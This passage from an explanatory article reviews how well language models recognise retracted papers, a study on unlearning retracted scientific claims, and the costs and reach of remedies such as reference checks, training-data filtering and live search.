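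GPT OSS recognized 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Gemma 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek 19 (12 percent). Each model classified the rest as not retracted. These were famous cases, so the models would probably do even worse on an obscure paper with a few fabricated references.

The correct answers weren't just lucky guesses. All three models recognized the same 14 retractions, where chance would predict about half an article. They also rarely accused sound papers. Thelwall asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and with the full text the models made 55 false claims in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11 percent. (Nearly half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format.)

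Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it usually got the details wrong. Gemma's output attributed one superconductivity paper's retraction to reproducibility problems and fabricated data. According to the official notice, the paper misrepresented where the materials came from, how the team had measured them and how it had processed the data. For a sound mathematics article, one model fabricated an entire retraction notice, including a journal the article had never appeared in and a DOI ending in "xxxx". Such a notice could damage an honest author's reputation if someone published it.

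The test may understate what the models had learned. The prompt asked for answers about the article "from its title and abstract", and the models often replied, reasonably, that the text they had been given didn't mention a retraction. A better prompt would ask for information about the article from any source. A second prompt, closer to ordinary use, could ask for a summary of the research to see whether the model mentions the retraction.

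Models recognized retractions much better from labels in the text than from memory. Thelwall's set of supposedly sound articles accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models identified these as retracted in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, and reading a label in the supplied text is different from learning it in training. Still, the result suggests that the label belongs in the title, where it is more likely to be copied with the article than a notice on a separate page.

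Live search should also help, because it lets a model read the publisher's current page. Thelwall notes that the web versions of chatbots can check for retractions online, but he didn't test them. They would have to run a search first, and some commercial models don't reliably search even when told to.

### Removing a claim after training

A developer can try to remove a false claim that a model has learned by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), using claims from computer science and medicine, and 141 claims from 91 retracted papers.

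For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions of four types, such as multiple choice and true or false. The researchers kept a claim only if Olmo 3 7B could already answer questions of at least two types. They then divided the questions into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. If unlearning on one set removes the claim, the model should also fail on the other set. If it still answers the other set correctly, it has probably only learned to avoid certain answers to the questions used for unlearning.

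One of the methods, gradient difference, changes the model's internal numbers θ in small steps:

θ′ = θ − η·w_r·∇L_retain + η·w_f·∇L_forget

L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the listed answers a lower probability, and ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. The step size is η, and the two w's set the balance between keeping and forgetting. Each step makes the model better at questions it should still answer and worse at questions about the unwanted claims. Another method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to give the old answers a lower probability. The version in the table also trains on answers to keep.

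The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning on the retracted papers. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model, method and question set | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Questions on related papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
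| Olmo 3 7B, gradient difference, set 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, gradient difference, set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, set 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, set 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

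Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays with the questions used for unlearning, as the first and third rows show. In the other three rows it did spread, but the models also lost other knowledge. Olmo lost 19 points on questions about papers that the retracted ones had cited, and Llama lost 8 to 14 points on general knowledge. A developer would hardly accept such losses to remove 141 claims.

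Very low scores aren't evidence of forgetting either. Many questions have only two or four options, so a model that had never learned the claims should get at least a quarter right by guessing. Llama scored 1.8 percent, so it must have been avoiding the correct answers or responding in an unusable form. To avoid an answer consistently, a model needs some trace of that answer.

Another possible explanation for the results is that a model can answer some of the questions without having learned the claim from the paper. One claim in the computer science set is that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages, which someone who knows the field could guess. The Shared Imagination experiment showed that models can even pick the "right" answer to many multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist. So a model that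 still answers the second set may be working out the claim again. A cause or prevalence figure for an invented disease would make a cleaner test because it is much harder to guess.

Making a model forget a fabricated term may not be the right goal. A model that had forgotten bixonimania might still answer questions about it as if it were a real disease, so it would be better for the model to identify it as a hoax.

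### What each remedy costs and how far it reaches

Checking references at submission costs little in software but takes a lot of staff time. Scanning all of arXiv's September submissions would cost about $1,600 at the four cents per paper that Russinovich and his co-authors reported. But if each paper produced one false alarm that took five minutes to resolve, arXiv would need about 20 full-time staff for this alone. Taylor & Francis's practice of returning suspicious references to the authors avoids most of this work, since an author can usually produce a real source in a minute or two. It is probably the most efficient remedy, although it does nothing about papers already in print.

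Filtering training data could deal with some of those. The simplest method is to delete every document that contains a known fabricated term. This takes little effort, but it also deletes the articles that expose the error. Those articles are now the great majority of documents that mention "bixonimania", so a keyword filter would mostly remove corrections. If the filter used the Problematic Paper Screener's whole list, it would also delete many legitimate papers, because the list includes phrases with ordinary meanings.

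A more basic limitation of keyword filters is that they can target only terms somebody has already exposed. For well-publicized terms, the corpus probably also contains the correction, and a large model may learn it without filtering. The filter would be most useful for terms that are on a list of fingerprints but nobody has written about. A language model could read each match and remove only documents that use the term as if it were real, which would be practical for rare terms but much slower for common ones.

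Retracted papers are easier to handle because lists of them already exist. They make up so little of peS2o that a developer could delete them all with almost no loss in the model's performance. Adding "RETRACTED" to each title would preserve more information and might teach the model that the journal had withdrawn the work, but testing this would require training a model on labelled papers. Both methods would miss nearly everything in the Lancet audit, because the lists contain only papers that journals have retracted.

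Unlearning has the narrowest effect of these corrections because it changes only the model it is applied to. Paul and colleagues could run it on a single graphics processor and spent about $37 creating their questions, but they tested only small models. A developer would have to repeat it for every new model whose training text still contained the claim, and it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

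A model that searches online when it answers can pick up a correction as soon as it appears, without retraining. Search also helps prevent invented references. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit and found almost no fabrications, because these tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each reference. Some errors remained, including wrong details copied from the underlying index and citations of real papers that didn't support the claim.

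But search can find only the corrections that editors and indexes have made. In February 2026, a chatbot that looked up one of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit would almost always have found no warning on it.
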